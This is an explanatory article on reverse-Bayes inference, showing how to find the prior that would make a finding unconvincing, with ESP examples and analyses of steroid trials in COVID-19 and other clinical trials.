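# Reverse-Bayes inference: finding the prior that would make a result unconvincing, and judging whether that prior is plausible

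## What does it mean to run Bayes's theorem backwards?

Reverse-Bayes inference is a statistical method for judging how convincing a research finding should be. It works backwards through Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of data. Ordinarily, an analyst starts with what she believed before a study and computes what she should believe after it. In a reverse-Bayes analysis, she starts with a conclusion, usually the point where the finding would just stop being convincing, and computes the prior belief that would have led to it. Readers can then ask whether a reasonable person could have held that prior belief.

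The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1950, but few people took it up. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) brought the scattered later work together in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* and still judged the potential of the approach "largely unexplored".

### The terms, from one trial

Held and colleagues use seven trials of corticosteroids in patients hospitalised with COVID-19 as their running example. In the largest, RECOVERY, 95 of 324 patients on steroids died, compared with 283 of 683 patients without them. The odds of dying were therefore 95 to 229 in the first group and 283 to 400 in the second, giving an odds ratio of about 0.59. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of this ratio (here −0.53), because zero then means no effect and estimates follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution around the truth. The standard error,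 0.145, measures how far the estimate would typically be from the truth by chance. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-value, about −3.7.

The p-value is the probability of a z-value at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the one observed, if steroids made no difference (the null hypothesis). For RECOVERY it is 0.0002. The 95% confidence interval, −0.82 to −0.25, comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. A result is statistically significant at the level α = 0.05 when the 95% interval excludes zero. Neither the p-value nor the confidence interval gives the probability that steroids work.

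Calculating such a probability requires Bayes's theorem and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible effects that describes belief before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible effect. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so the total is one, gives the posterior, which describes belief after seeing the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. That figure is conditional on the prior and the assumed model of the data, and doesn't guarantee that either is good. This is why *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) prefers the more cautious name "Bayesian compatibility interval".

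The Bayes factor measures how well one hypothesis predicted the data relative to another, by dividing the probability of the data under the first by their probability under the second. If a hypothesis doesn't specify a quantity, such as the size of an effect, the probability of the data under that hypothesis is an average over the quantity's possible values, weighted by the prior. The Bayes factor is usually written BF01 when the null hypothesis is in the numerator, and values below 1 are then evidence against the null.

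A Bayesian conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives the formulas for an old example, in which an event has happened on every one of n occasions and we want the probability that it is a law of nature that it always happens. An analyst whose prior spreads belief evenly over all success rates between 0 and 1 will give the law a probability of zero, however large n becomes, because a rate of exactly 1 is a single point among infinitely many. A colleague who gives half of her prior belief to the law and spreads the rest evenly will give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 10/11 after nine successes. The data cannot settle which prior is right. Held and colleagues regard this "Problem of Priors" as the most persistent obstacle to Bayesian methods, and reverse-Bayes inference is one response to it.

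### Solving for the prior

For two rival hypotheses, H1 (there is something there) and H0 (there is nothing), Bayes's theorem has a compact form in terms of odds:

Pr(H1 | data) / Pr(H0 | data) = [Pr(data | H1) / Pr(data | H0)] × [Pr(H1) / Pr(H0)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. (The likelihood ratio has H1 on top, so it is the inverse of BF01.) The forward user supplies the prior odds and multiplies. The reverse user decides which posterior odds would be just convincing and divides:

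Pr(H1) / Pr(H0) = [Pr(H1 | data) / Pr(H0 | data)] ÷ [Pr(data | H1) / Pr(data | H0)]

The algebra for running Bayes's theorem backwards is trivial. Good argued that the theorem is a consistency condition linking the prior, the likelihood and the posterior, so any two of them determine the third, and that, despite the names, nobody has to judge the prior before the posterior. The cut-off is the level of evidence at which a finding just starts or stops being convincing. The required prior is the one that, combined with the observed data, puts the conclusion exactly at the cut-off.

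In the problem about laws, n successes out of n are n + 1 times as probable under the law as under the evenly spread alternative. If the cut-off is even posterior odds, the required prior odds for the law are 1/(n + 1), or 1 to 10 after nine successes. The two analysts no longer need to agree on a prior, only to say whether their own prior odds are above or below 1 to 10, and why.

### Twenty digits in a row

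Good's own example, which Held and colleagues think may be the first published reverse-Bayes calculation, was about extra-sensory perception (ESP). Someone tries to guess n random digits, each between 0 and 9, and gets every one right. The probability of this is 1 if the person has perfect ESP and 10^−n if they are guessing, so the likelihood ratio in favour of ESP is 10^n. If the cut-off is even posterior odds, the required prior odds in favour of ESP are 10^−n.

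After 20 correct digits, anyone whose prior odds on ESP exceeded 10^−20 should think it more likely than not; after 3, the prior odds would have to exceed 10^−3. A stricter cut-off changes little, because a reader who wants a posterior probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, needs prior odds only 19 times as large. The calculation doesn't require sceptics and enthusiasts to agree on a prior for ESP, which they would never have done. But a sceptic who is unconvinced by 20 digits has to defend prior odds below one in a hundred billion billion, and an enthusiast who is persuaded by 3 has to defend prior odds above one in a thousand.

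These numbers hold only if luck is the sole alternative to ESP. In a later version with forty cards of five kinds, where the chance of a perfect run is 5^−40, Good defined the null hypothesis as no ESP and no cheating, conscious or unconscious. That is a strong assumption. Diaconis (1978), who examined how researchers design and evaluate ESP experiments, found that cheating by subjects and unconscious sensory cues were common problems and were hard to recognise from published records. Suppose a reader allows one chance in 10,000 that some trick produced the perfect run. The probability of 20 correct digits without ESP is then about 10^−4 instead of 10^−20, and so are the required prior odds, which further correct digits will not lower.

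The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through such a case in a section on *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. Gloria Stewart had reportedly named 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, where chance would give about 7,420, a gap of 25.8 standard deviations. If telepathy and chance are the only hypotheses, and the prior for telepathy is not especially small, the posterior probability of telepathy begins with more than a hundred nines. Jaynes was still unconvinced, because he could think of many forms of what he called deception, from slips in record-keeping to selective reporting and outright fraud. Each would have produced the reported data about as easily as telepathy, and each seemed to him more probable beforehand. To convince such a reader, an advocate of ESP must first bring the reader's total prior probability for deception below the prior probability for ESP. In any reverse-Bayes calculation,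 the required prior is only as reliable as the list of hypotheses and the model of the data behind the likelihood.

### The device of imaginary results

Good's calculation is useful even if nobody actually guesses any digits. A person can imagine the experiment, ask how many correct guesses would leave her undecided, and work out her prior from the answer. Good called this the device of imaginary results. Jaynes took it up in the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), and argued that it should work because people have a feel for plausibility only near even odds. Most people have no idea what to say when asked directly for the probability that Mr Smith can read minds, and "zero" is too dogmatic, because no amount of evidence could ever change it. But they can at least begin to answer if asked how long a run of correct guesses would leave them perplexed.

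Jaynes put his prior odds for ESP at 10^−10, or −100 decibels on a scale of ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. This corresponds to ten correct digits in a row. Mrs Stewart's results did not lead him to revise it, because the device lets its user imagine that ESP and pure chance are the only possibilities, even though the real world offers others. He recommended the device for the many cases where prior information seems too vague to yield prior probabilities: "it stimulates our thinking and tells us how to assign them after ..." He also thought that more formal principles might one day make it unnecessary.

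Good later observed in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003) that a juror will find it hard to estimate the odds of guilt before hearing any evidence, but less hard partway through the trial, after hearing some of it. The remaining evidence then updates those odds through its Bayes factor.

The device is hard to use when the probability of the evidence is unknown. A reader of Jaynes ran into this problem when trying his exercise on whether Julius Caesar was a real person. In a forum post titled *I need help*, the reader imagined finding that Caesar's crypt was missing and that a reliable ancient historian had never mentioned him. Both discoveries would raise doubts, but the exercise requires estimating how probable each would be if Caesar did exist. The reader put the missing crypt at roughly 2 in 350, based on known cases of rulers whose bodies were no longer in their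 graves, but had no basis for estimating the probability of the historian's silence. Random digits suit the device because anyone can compute the probability of a lucky run, but most historical questions don't allow a similar calculation. A commenter added that people tend to neglect how improbable a claim was to begin with, so they may declare themselves undecided too early and work back to a prior that is too high.

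Statisticians also disagreed about whether the resulting number is a probability. In a discussion in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), C. B. Winsten objected that a number worked out from someone's reaction to evidence is only a weight summarising that reaction, and should be called a probability only if the person goes on to use it in a further experiment. L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of subjective probability, replied that it was the same kind of thing as a prior stated in advance. Savage seems right about anyone who intends to be consistent, since they will use the same number in the further experiment, but Winsten's description is more accurate for someone whose reactions are inconsistent.

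### When the unknown is a quantity

Most research findings concern the size of an effect, so the prior and the posterior are distributions rather than single odds. The reversal has the same form. Since the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, the prior is proportional to the posterior divided by the likelihood.

With normal distributions this becomes simple arithmetic, provided one works with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. A precise distribution is a narrow one. Let the estimate be x with precision κ = 1/σ², where σ is its standard error. Let the prior have mean μ and precision δ, and the posterior mean μ′ and precision δ′. The forward rules are

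δ′ = δ + κ

μ′ = (μδ + xκ) / δ′

Precisions add, and the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision. Solving the same two equations for the prior gives

δ = δ′ − κ

μ = (μ′δ′ − xκ) / δ

Held and colleagues illustrate the inversion by removing RECOVERY from the pooled result of the seven steroid trials. They assume that all seven trials estimate one common effect, so pooling amounts to applying the forward rules trial by trial from a starting precision of zero. The pooled log odds ratio is −0.42, with a precision of 83.8. RECOVERY alone has an estimate of −0.53 and a precision of 1/0.145², or about 47.6. Subtracting the precisions leaves 36.1, and the second rule gives a mean of −0.26 (both from unrounded figures). This is the prior that RECOVERY would update to the pooled result, and it is also the pooled result of the other six trials.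 As an odds ratio, it is about 0.77, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.56 to 1.07, so the other six trials alone would not have excluded "no effect" from the interval.

The inversion does not always have a solution. In the normal model, combining a prior with data adds their precisions, so every posterior that an analyst could reach is more precise than the data alone. A posterior standard deviation of 0.2 after RECOVERY, for example, would mean a precision of 25. The trial alone has a precision of 47.6, so the prior would need a precision of about −22.6, which is impossible because no distribution has a negative variance. Dividing the posterior by the likelihood fails for the same reason. If the posterior is the wider of the two curves, the quotient grows without limit away from the centre and cannot be rescaled to total one. A solution therefore requires δ′ > κ. If the two are equal, the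 prior precision is zero, which corresponds to a flat prior with no information in it, and the formula for the mean breaks down.

*Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors* (2026) asks in general terms, for both classical and quantum systems, when a prior exists that connects a process that generates evidence, the evidence observed and a conclusion fixed in advance. It calls the search for such a prior "prior hacking", which is close to some statisticians' accusation that the whole reverse-Bayes approach is cheating.

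### From a cut-off to a prior

Taking RECOVERY out of the pool was easy because the whole posterior was known, both its mean and its precision. A reader who wants to challenge a finding has only a cut-off for the posterior, for example that the 95% credible interval should just touch zero. That gives her one equation, but a normal prior has two unknowns, its mean and its precision.

An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 has a confidence interval from about 1 to 5, well above zero. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.86 pulls the lower end of the credible interval down to zero. So do normal priors with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.34, and with mean −2 and standard deviation 1.67. The first prior describes someone who doubts that the effect is large in either direction, while the third describes someone who expects an effect of the opposite sign but holds that view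 loosely. A continuous curve of other normal priors between these has the same result, and so do some priors that are not normal, such as those with a lump of probability at exactly zero.

The analyst therefore has to choose a family of priors first and leave one feature free. To challenge a statistically significant finding, Held and colleagues use a sceptical prior, a normal distribution centred at zero, which leaves only the width to find. Zero is a natural centre for a doubter who has no view on the effect's direction, and a single width is easy to compare with what people know about similar effects. Even if the required prior looks implausible in one family, another family may contain a more plausible one.

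Sensitivity analysis also addresses doubt about the prior, but the analyst runs the theorem forwards from several priors she already considers plausible and checks how much the conclusion changes. In reverse-Bayes inference, she fixes the conclusion, solves for the prior that would produce it, and then judges whether that prior is plausible. An example in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) illustrates both approaches. Priors with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.5 give Bayes factors (BF01) of 0.83 and 1.47, on opposite sides of 1. A reverse-Bayes analyst would have solved for the standard deviation at which the Bayes factor equals 1, which is 0.99.

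Every version of the method follows the same three steps:

1. Set a cut-off. It may be even odds, a 95% credible interval with zero at its edge, or a Bayes factor of some agreed size.
2. Derive the required prior. This means choosing a family, checking that a solution exists, and solving for the feature left free.
3. Judge whether that prior is plausible. The algebra is no help here, and the judgement has to draw on what people know about the subject: earlier trials, the usual size of effects in the field or, for Good's guesser of digits, how often people cheat.

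## How sceptical must one be to doubt a statistically significant result?

A reader can measure how sceptical she must be to doubt a statistically significant result by finding the width of the sceptical prior that puts one edge of the 95% credible interval exactly at zero. Robert Matthews proposed this calculation for clinical trials in 2001. In *Beyond ‘significance’* (2018), he extended it to non-significant findings and called the whole procedure the Analysis of Credibility.

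Matthews imagines a "fair-minded" sceptic, who thinks that no effect is most likely but accepts that there may be some effect. Without that concession the exercise would be pointless, because anyone can dismiss any evidence by making the prior narrow enough. The important quantity is how narrow the prior must be to do this.

### Finding the width

Let θ̂ be the estimate, σ its standard error and z its z-value. The sceptical prior has mean 0 and variance τ² = gσ², where g is the relative prior variance. Adding the precisions of the prior and the data gives a posterior with

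mean = kθ̂ and variance = kσ², where k = g/(1 + g)

Since k lies between 0 and 1, the prior shrinks the estimate towards zero by the factor k. It shrinks the standard deviation too, but only by √k, so the posterior mean lies √k × |z| standard deviations from zero instead of |z|. A 95% credible interval reaches 1.96 posterior standard deviations either side of its mean. (Other levels of α need other multipliers, so call this one z_crit.) The interval therefore just touches zero when

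√k × |z| = z_crit

Squaring gives k = z_crit²/z², and putting g/(1 + g) back in place of k gives

g = 1 / (z²/z_crit² − 1)

If |z| is below z_crit, the finding was not significant to begin with, so g is negative and no such prior exists.

The scepticism limit S is the edge of the range that holds 95% of this prior, so S = z_crit × τ. A reader can compute it directly from a published confidence interval with limits L and U. Half the width of that interval is z_crit × σ, and the product UL equals θ̂² − z_crit²σ². Substituting both into the formula for g leaves

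S = (U − L)² / (4√(UL))

The range from −S to S is the critical prior interval. For odds ratios, the reader first takes logarithms of the confidence limits, then converts S back to an odds ratio.

Someone with a zero-centred normal prior will remain unconvinced by the finding exactly when that prior is no wider than the critical prior interval. A small S therefore makes the finding harder to doubt, since only people who all but rule out larger effects can still doubt it.

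### Why borderline results are easy to doubt

The formula for g has a steep slope near the edge of significance, as a few values show (all for α = 0.05).

| z-value | p-value | g | S, in standard errors | S, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.046 | 24 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
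| 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

At a z-value of 2.0, a very vague prior is enough to make the result unconvincing, because it only has to bring the z-value down to 1.96. The sceptic can allow for effects nearly five times as large as the estimate and still get a posterior interval that touches zero. At a z-value of 5.0, she has to be nearly sure beforehand that the effect is less than a fifth of the estimate.

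Held (2018) illustrates the same point in *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p < 0.005* with two confidence intervals of equal width, 1 to 4 and 1/3 to 10/3. Both are significant, but S is 1.1 for the first and 2.1 for the second. Moving the estimate from 2.5 to 1.83 almost doubles S, so a less sceptical prior is enough to make the result unconvincing.

The p-value determines g, but S also depends on the standard error. Matthews compares two invented trials with the same p-value, 0.001, and the same 20% response rate among untreated patients. In the trial of 100 patients, 52% of the treated group respond, for an odds ratio of 4.33 (interval 1.78 to 10.5). In the trial of 1,000 patients, 29% respond, for an odds ratio of 1.63 (1.22 to 2.18). The scepticism limits, as odds ratios, are 2.0 for the small trial and 1.24 for the large one. Matthews argues that this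 supports the common intuition that the large trial is more convincing.

The conclusion seems right, but it does not follow from the algebra alone. On the log scale, S is the same fraction of the estimate in both trials, a little under half, because their p-values match. The large trial is harder to doubt only when a reader compares the limits with the effects that treatments usually have. Someone who thinks that few treatments double the odds of a response can easily doubt the small trial, but to doubt the large one they would have to think that few treatments raise the odds by even a quarter.

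### What a doubter of RECOVERY must believe

For the RECOVERY trial of steroids in COVID-19, the z-value of −3.7 gives g = 0.39 (from unrounded figures), so the prior's variance must be about two and a half times smaller than the estimate's. The confidence limits, −0.82 and −0.25, give

S = (−0.25 + 0.82)² / (4√(0.82 × 0.25)) = 0.325 / 1.81 = 0.18

As odds ratios, Held and colleagues put the critical prior interval at 0.84 to 1.19.

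So a doubter must have believed, before the trial, that steroids were as likely to raise the odds of death as to lower them, with only a one in 40 chance that they lowered the odds by more than 16%. In RECOVERY, 41% of the patients without steroids died. Cutting the odds by 16% would lower that death rate to about 37%, or about four fewer deaths per hundred patients. The observed difference was twelve per hundred. Judging whether a well-informed person could have been so pessimistic requires evidence from outside the trial.

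Even this doubter ends up with a 97.5% probability that steroids reduce deaths. Her posterior is centred on an odds ratio of 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.00. She is "unconvinced" only in the sense that she has not passed a conventional cut-off. To end up with no more than a 90% probability of benefit, she would have needed a prior with 95% of its probability between odds ratios of about 0.90 and 1.11.

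Held and colleagues also describe the sceptical prior as an imaginary earlier trial, using a method of the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. With a death rate like RECOVERY's, this trial would have had 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each arm. The RECOVERY comparison had 1,007 patients in all. To doubt its result, someone would have to be as sceptical as if she had already seen a trial about twice that size in which steroids made no difference.

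The sceptic needs a stronger prior to doubt the pooled result of all seven steroid trials. The pooled effect is smaller than RECOVERY's (an odds ratio of 0.66 instead of 0.59), but it is more precise, and S falls to 0.13. To remain unconvinced, she must think it unlikely that steroids cut the odds of death by more than 12%. Such a prior carries as much information as about 20 unpublished trials of average precision that found no effect. Held and colleagues show that this number matches the "fail-safe N", an older measure of how many missing null studies would make a pooled result non-significant.

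### Sceptics chosen in advance

Statisticians were already using sceptical priors in the forward direction. In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) proposed a standard sceptical prior to represent "an adversary who will need to be disillusioned by the data". It is normal, centred on zero, and gives a 5% probability to effects larger than the one the trial's planners hoped to detect. For a trial with a conventional sample size, this prior carries as much information as a trial about a quarter of the planned size in which the treatments performed equally. A committee that wants to stop a trial early because the treatment seems to work should first check whether the data would also convince this sceptic.

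One example is a trial of levamisole and 5-fluorouracil, two drugs given to patients after surgery for bowel cancer. The trial's hazard ratio was the death rate without the drugs divided by the death rate with them, so values above 1 favour treatment. The planners had aimed to detect a ratio of 1.35, which made the sceptic's prior equivalent to 120 deaths with no difference between the groups. After 192 deaths in the trial, the estimated ratio was about 1.5. The sceptic's posterior interval ran from 1.03 to 1.60, so she accepted that the drugs had some effect.

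Running the same example backwards gives g almost exactly 1. The required prior carries as much information as about 192 deaths, the number the trial had recorded, and the critical prior interval runs from 0.75 to 1.33. The forward analysis gives one sceptic's conclusion, whereas the reverse analysis separates the sceptics whom the trial would convince from those it would not. The reverse analysis also doesn't depend on the effect the planners hoped for. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warned that if that effect is unrealistically large, their recipe produces a prior too wide to be as sceptical as intended.

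They also thought the levamisole trial might reasonably have continued, because the sceptic's best estimate, 1.28, fell short of the 1.33 that would justify the drugs' toxicity, inconvenience and cost. Matthews puts his cut-off at no effect, so a finding can convince his sceptic and still be too small to matter. A reader who cares about a minimum worthwhile benefit can instead solve for the prior that brings the lower limit of the credible interval down to that benefit.

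### Challenging a non-significant result

Readers often conclude that a treatment does not work when the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. Testing that conclusion requires an optimistic prior instead of a sceptical one. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used an "enthusiastic" prior, centred on the effect the trial's planners hoped for and as wide as the sceptical prior. In a trial of misonidazole, a drug meant to strengthen radiotherapy, even the enthusiastic prior led to a posterior probability of only 1.6% that the benefit was large enough to justify the risk of nerve damage.

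Matthews's counterpart to the sceptical prior is the advocacy prior, a normal prior centred on a real effect that makes a non-significant finding just convincing. Its mean μ and standard deviation τ are both unknown, so he adds the condition that the lower limit of the prior's 95% range is zero. The advocate is therefore nearly sure that there is some benefit, but accepts an upper bound on its size. This condition gives μ = z_crit × τ, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is always 1/1.96, or 0.51. The advocate is as confident as someone with no earlier opinion would be after seeing a study that was only just significant.

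For a positive estimate, the posterior mean divided by the posterior standard deviation is

(z/σ + z_crit/τ) / √(1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Setting this equal to z_crit, squaring and solving gives τ = 2z × z_crit × σ / (z_crit² − z²). Multiplying by z_crit gives the mean:

μ = 2θ̂ / (1 − z²/z_crit²)

Since the prior's range starts at zero and is symmetric about μ, it ends at 2μ. Matthews calls this end the advocacy limit. In terms of the confidence limits it is

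AL = −(U + L)(U − L)² / (2UL)

Both results also hold for negative estimates, with the range then running down from zero.

In REMAP-CAP, a smaller trial of steroids in COVID-19, 26 of 105 patients on steroids died, compared with 29 of 92 without them. The log odds ratio was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.29 and a p-value of 0.29. The advocacy limit is −1.89, or 0.15 as an odds ratio, so the advocacy range runs from no reduction in the odds of death to an 85% reduction. Held and colleagues translate the prior, which is centred on an odds ratio of 0.39, into an imaginary trial with 11 deaths among 83 treated patients and 11 among 39 untreated ones. For an advocate, outside evidence of that modest size would be enough to bring the combined result past the cut-off.

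The advocate's prior already just excludes zero, so REMAP-CAP has not persuaded her of anything. The advocacy limit is the largest effect she could have expected without the trial's more modest estimate moving her back below the cut-off. Held and colleagues attribute the width of the range to the small size of the trial, but the formula does not support that reading. With the same estimate and a quarter of the patients, the range would be narrower, ending at a 76% reduction. Because the advocate's prior only just excludes zero, even a small trial can move her below the cut-off if its estimate is lower than she expected.

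For a given estimate, the range widens as the result approaches significance. Two of Matthews's invented trials have p-values of 0.08 and 0.06, and although one trial is ten times the size of the other, both have advocacy limits far above an odds ratio of 100, too high to restrict an advocate usefully. If the estimate is in the opposite direction to the claimed effect, the formula gives a limit on the wrong side of zero, and Matthews then accepts the non-significance as credible. The advocate may still object, but she has to construct and defend her own prior.

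### Solving for the mean instead

Sondhi, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian additional evidence for decision making under small sample uncertainty*, instead set the prior's standard deviation equal to the study's standard error and solve for the prior's mean, which they call the tipping point. A normal prior enters the calculation in the same way as a normally distributed study estimate, so they can treat the prior as a future study of equal precision, and the tipping point as the result that study would need to make the original finding unconvincing.

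Sondhi and colleagues applied this to records of patients with a genetic subtype of advanced colorectal cancer, 118 of whom had received bevacizumab with their chemotherapy and only 7 cetuximab. The hazard ratio for death was 0.42 in favour of bevacizumab, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.23. The tipping point was 0.52. An earlier study of 37 such patients had found a ratio of 0.13, so they concluded that the question deserved more research.

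They found the tipping point by numerical search and wrote that it had no closed formula. Pawel, Held and Matthews (2022), in *Comment on “Bayesian additional evidence for decision making under small sample uncertainty”*, supplied one. Two equally precise studies have a pooled estimate halfway between them and a pooled standard error of σ/√2. For a positive estimate, the pooled interval therefore touches zero when the second study finds

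√2 × z_crit × σ − θ̂

For a negative estimate, the first term changes sign. For RECOVERY, this gives a tipping point at an odds ratio of about 1.14. A second trial of the same precision would have had to show that steroids raised the odds of death by about 14% for the combined result to lose significance. For REMAP-CAP, the tipping point is an odds ratio of about 0.58.

Sondhi and colleagues objected that Matthews's ranges can be wide enough to contain any effect. That description is accurate for their own example, where the advocacy range runs from a hazard ratio of 1 down to about 0.00004. Pawel and colleagues replied that a very wide range is useful because it shows that little further evidence is needed. They also objected that the tipping point is valid only for evidence at least as precise as the original study. If the earlier study had found a hazard ratio of 0.05 with an interval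 from 0.015 to 0.16, it would have given stronger support than the actual 0.13, but its interval would have been too wide for the tipping point to apply.

The steroid trials show the opposite problem. RECOVERY's odds ratio of 0.59 falls just short of REMAP-CAP's tipping point of 0.58, yet pooling the two trials excludes "no effect" by a wide margin. RECOVERY is nearly five times as precise as REMAP-CAP, and at that precision the tipping point moves to about 0.78. The advocacy range handles this case correctly because RECOVERY's confidence interval lies inside it. Pawel and colleagues note that any outside study whose interval lies inside the range is certain to make the combined result exclude "no effect".

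However, that guarantee covers only evidence that would have been significant by itself, because an interval inside the advocacy range already excludes zero. The tipping point is more useful to someone planning to repeat a small study, because it can show when two non-significant studies are convincing together. If a repeat of the colorectal study found a hazard ratio of 0.52 with the same precision, it would not be significant by itself, but the two studies together would reach the cut-off. Pawel and colleagues describe another option for the same purpose, fixing the prior's mean at the original estimate and solving for its width. For REMAP-CAP, the second study would need the same estimate and about two and a half times the precision.

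### A sceptic with heavier tails

All these constructions use normal priors. Matthews concedes that these may model scepticism poorly in particular cases, and defends them mainly because most researchers couldn't do the computing that other shapes require. To doubt a finding as strong as RECOVERY's, a sceptic with a normal prior must give a probability of about one in 500 million to an effect as large as the one the trial observed, which is hard to call fair-minded.

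Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, argue that nobody knows their own beliefs well enough to say that they follow a normal curve rather than one with heavier tails. The tails matter most when the prior and the data disagree. A normal prior pulls the estimate towards its mean in proportion to the distance between that mean and the data, however large the distance. With a Cauchy prior, which is bell-shaped but has tails that fall away very slowly, the pull fades as the disagreement grows.

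Their main example is a rotavirus vaccine that worked much better in Finland than in Venezuela. The Venezuelan trial alone gave an odds ratio of 0.48 for gastroenteritis. When they used the Finnish result as a normal prior, the estimate fell to 0.37, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.49. With a Cauchy prior of the same centre and scale, it was 0.47, almost the same as from the Venezuelan trial alone. They consider this the sensible answer because the trial researchers had concluded that children in the two countries responded differently.

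A sceptical prior whose influence fades in this way must be more extreme in some other respect to resist a strong finding. We can see how by solving numerically for the zero-centred Cauchy prior that makes one end of RECOVERY's credible interval touch zero.

| Sceptic of RECOVERY | Middle half of the prior (odds ratios) | Middle 95% of the prior (odds ratios) | Prior probability of an odds ratio of 0.59 or lower |
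|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.84 to 1.19 | about 1 in 500 million |
| Cauchy | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.78 to 1.28 | about 1 in 90 |

The Cauchy sceptic is far more open to a large effect than the normal sceptic, and her 95% range is wider, but she must also believe there is a 50% chance that steroids change the odds of death by no more than about 2% in either direction. Comparing only the 95% ranges would miss this and make her look like the more moderate of the two. A few treatments with very large effects would be enough to discredit the normal sceptic. To discredit the Cauchy sceptic, an opponent would have to show that effects so close to zero are less common than she supposes.

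## Which priors of any shape lead to a given decision?

A normal prior and a Cauchy prior can each leave a reader unconvinced by RECOVERY, and so can countless priors from neither family. The biostatisticians Bradley Carlin, Thomas Louis and Daniel Sargent took a clinical trial's data as given, fixed a decision, such as stopping the trial, and tried to describe all the priors that would lead to it. Their work began in the early 1990s and appeared in 1996. The 1996 paper by Carlin and Louis is the earliest that Held and colleagues list among studies using reverse-Bayes reasoning to judge new research claims.

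### Whom a trial has to convince

Carlin and Sargent used data from a trial of whether the drug pyrimethamine could prevent toxoplasmic encephalitis in people infected with HIV. This brain infection was a major cause of death among patients with AIDS. Chaloner, Church and colleagues (1992) describe how the planners chose the trial's size in *Graphical elicitation of a prior distribution for a clinical trial*. The planners worked from an estimate that 30% of untreated patients would develop encephalitis within two and a half years, and assumed that the drug would halve that rate. Because the drug could be toxic, the investigators thought that only a large reduction, perhaps as high as 50%, would justify giving it routinely.

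A committee that monitors such a trial periodically reviews the results and decides whether the trial should continue. It could use its own prior, but stopping early does little good if the people who have to act on the result don't believe it. Carlin and Sargent (1996), in *Robust Bayesian approaches for clinical trial monitoring*, include doctors, patients, politicians and journalists among these people. Chaloner and colleagues suggest that a committee could stop when a majority of the interested parties would agree on what the results mean in practice. To apply that rule, the committee needs to know something about their priors.

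Chaloner and colleagues therefore interviewed five AIDS experts: three physicians, a manager of clinical studies and an epidemiologist. Each first gave a best guess of the share of untreated patients who would develop encephalitis within two years. Assuming that guess was correct, the expert then described a probability distribution for the share among patients assigned to pyrimethamine. She began with quartiles, the three values that divide the distribution into four equally probable parts. A computer drew a matching curve, which she could adjust with sliders and then redraw freehand with a mouse. The program converted the result into a prior for the treatment effect.

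The experts disagreed widely about the two-year rate of encephalitis without treatment, with four of them putting it at 18%, 20%, 65% and 75%. The fifth, Expert A, a physician at a university clinic, gave a prior for encephalitis or death combined, with a best guess of 69% without treatment. The trial's planned analysis set aside deaths from other causes, but Expert A refused to do so because a patient saved from encephalitis might soon die of something else.

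The exact curves were also less reliable than they looked. Under the trial's statistical model, an expert's prior for the treatment effect should be the same whether the questions are about two years or three. Chaloner and colleagues asked three of the experts both sets of questions, and the resulting priors differed too much for this assumption to hold. An expert can state a few points on her curve with some confidence, but the shape between and beyond them depends partly on how the interviewer asks, so it makes sense to consider every shape that fits those points.

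### Sorting priors by the decision they produce

Suppose positive values of the effect θ mean benefit, and the committee will stop once the posterior probability of no benefit (θ at or below zero) is 2.5% or less. For a positive estimate, this cut-off is reached when the lower end of the 95% credible interval is zero.

Any prior divides into a part at or below zero, with total probability q, and a part above zero, with probability 1 − q. Let A₋ be the average likelihood of the data over the first part, weighted by the prior, and A₊ the average over the second. Bayes's theorem then gives

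Pr(θ ≤ 0 | data) = qA₋ / (qA₋ + (1 − q)A₊)

This is at most 2.5% when

qA₋ / ((1 − q)A₊) ≤ 1/39

The inequality applies to a prior of any shape. Someone whose prior satisfies it would stop the trial and anyone else would continue, so the data divide any collection of priors into two groups. Carlin and Sargent's approach, called "prior partitioning", is based on this division. A committee can describe the two groups without deciding which prior is right, and then consider whether the people it needs to convince have priors in the first group.

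Both qA₋ and (1 − q)A₊ are sums over the prior, so if two priors each satisfy the inequality, any weighted average of them does too. Data that would persuade two experts separately would therefore also persuade a colleague who splits her belief between their views, and the same holds if both experts would continue. This lets a committee find the limits of a large class of priors by checking its most extreme members.

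### Four classes of priors

Carlin and Sargent worked through four classes of priors, from wide to narrow. The first contains every prior with certain prespecified quantiles, such as the quartiles, which are the points below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the probability lies. The shape is otherwise unrestricted, so these priors can have gaps, spikes and several peaks. The second class also requires the prior to be quasi-unimodal, a looser version of having a single peak that statisticians introduced because the strict version can be hard to compute with. The third consists of mixtures of normal distributions, which are smooth but can still combine, for example, a narrow hump near zero with a broad one elsewhere. The fourth is the ordinary normal family, for which the previous section gave formulas.

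The narrower classes of priors gave more precise results, but those results apply only to people whose beliefs have the assumed form. A wide class covers almost anyone's belief, but it may contain so many oddly shaped priors that some lead to each decision, whatever the data.

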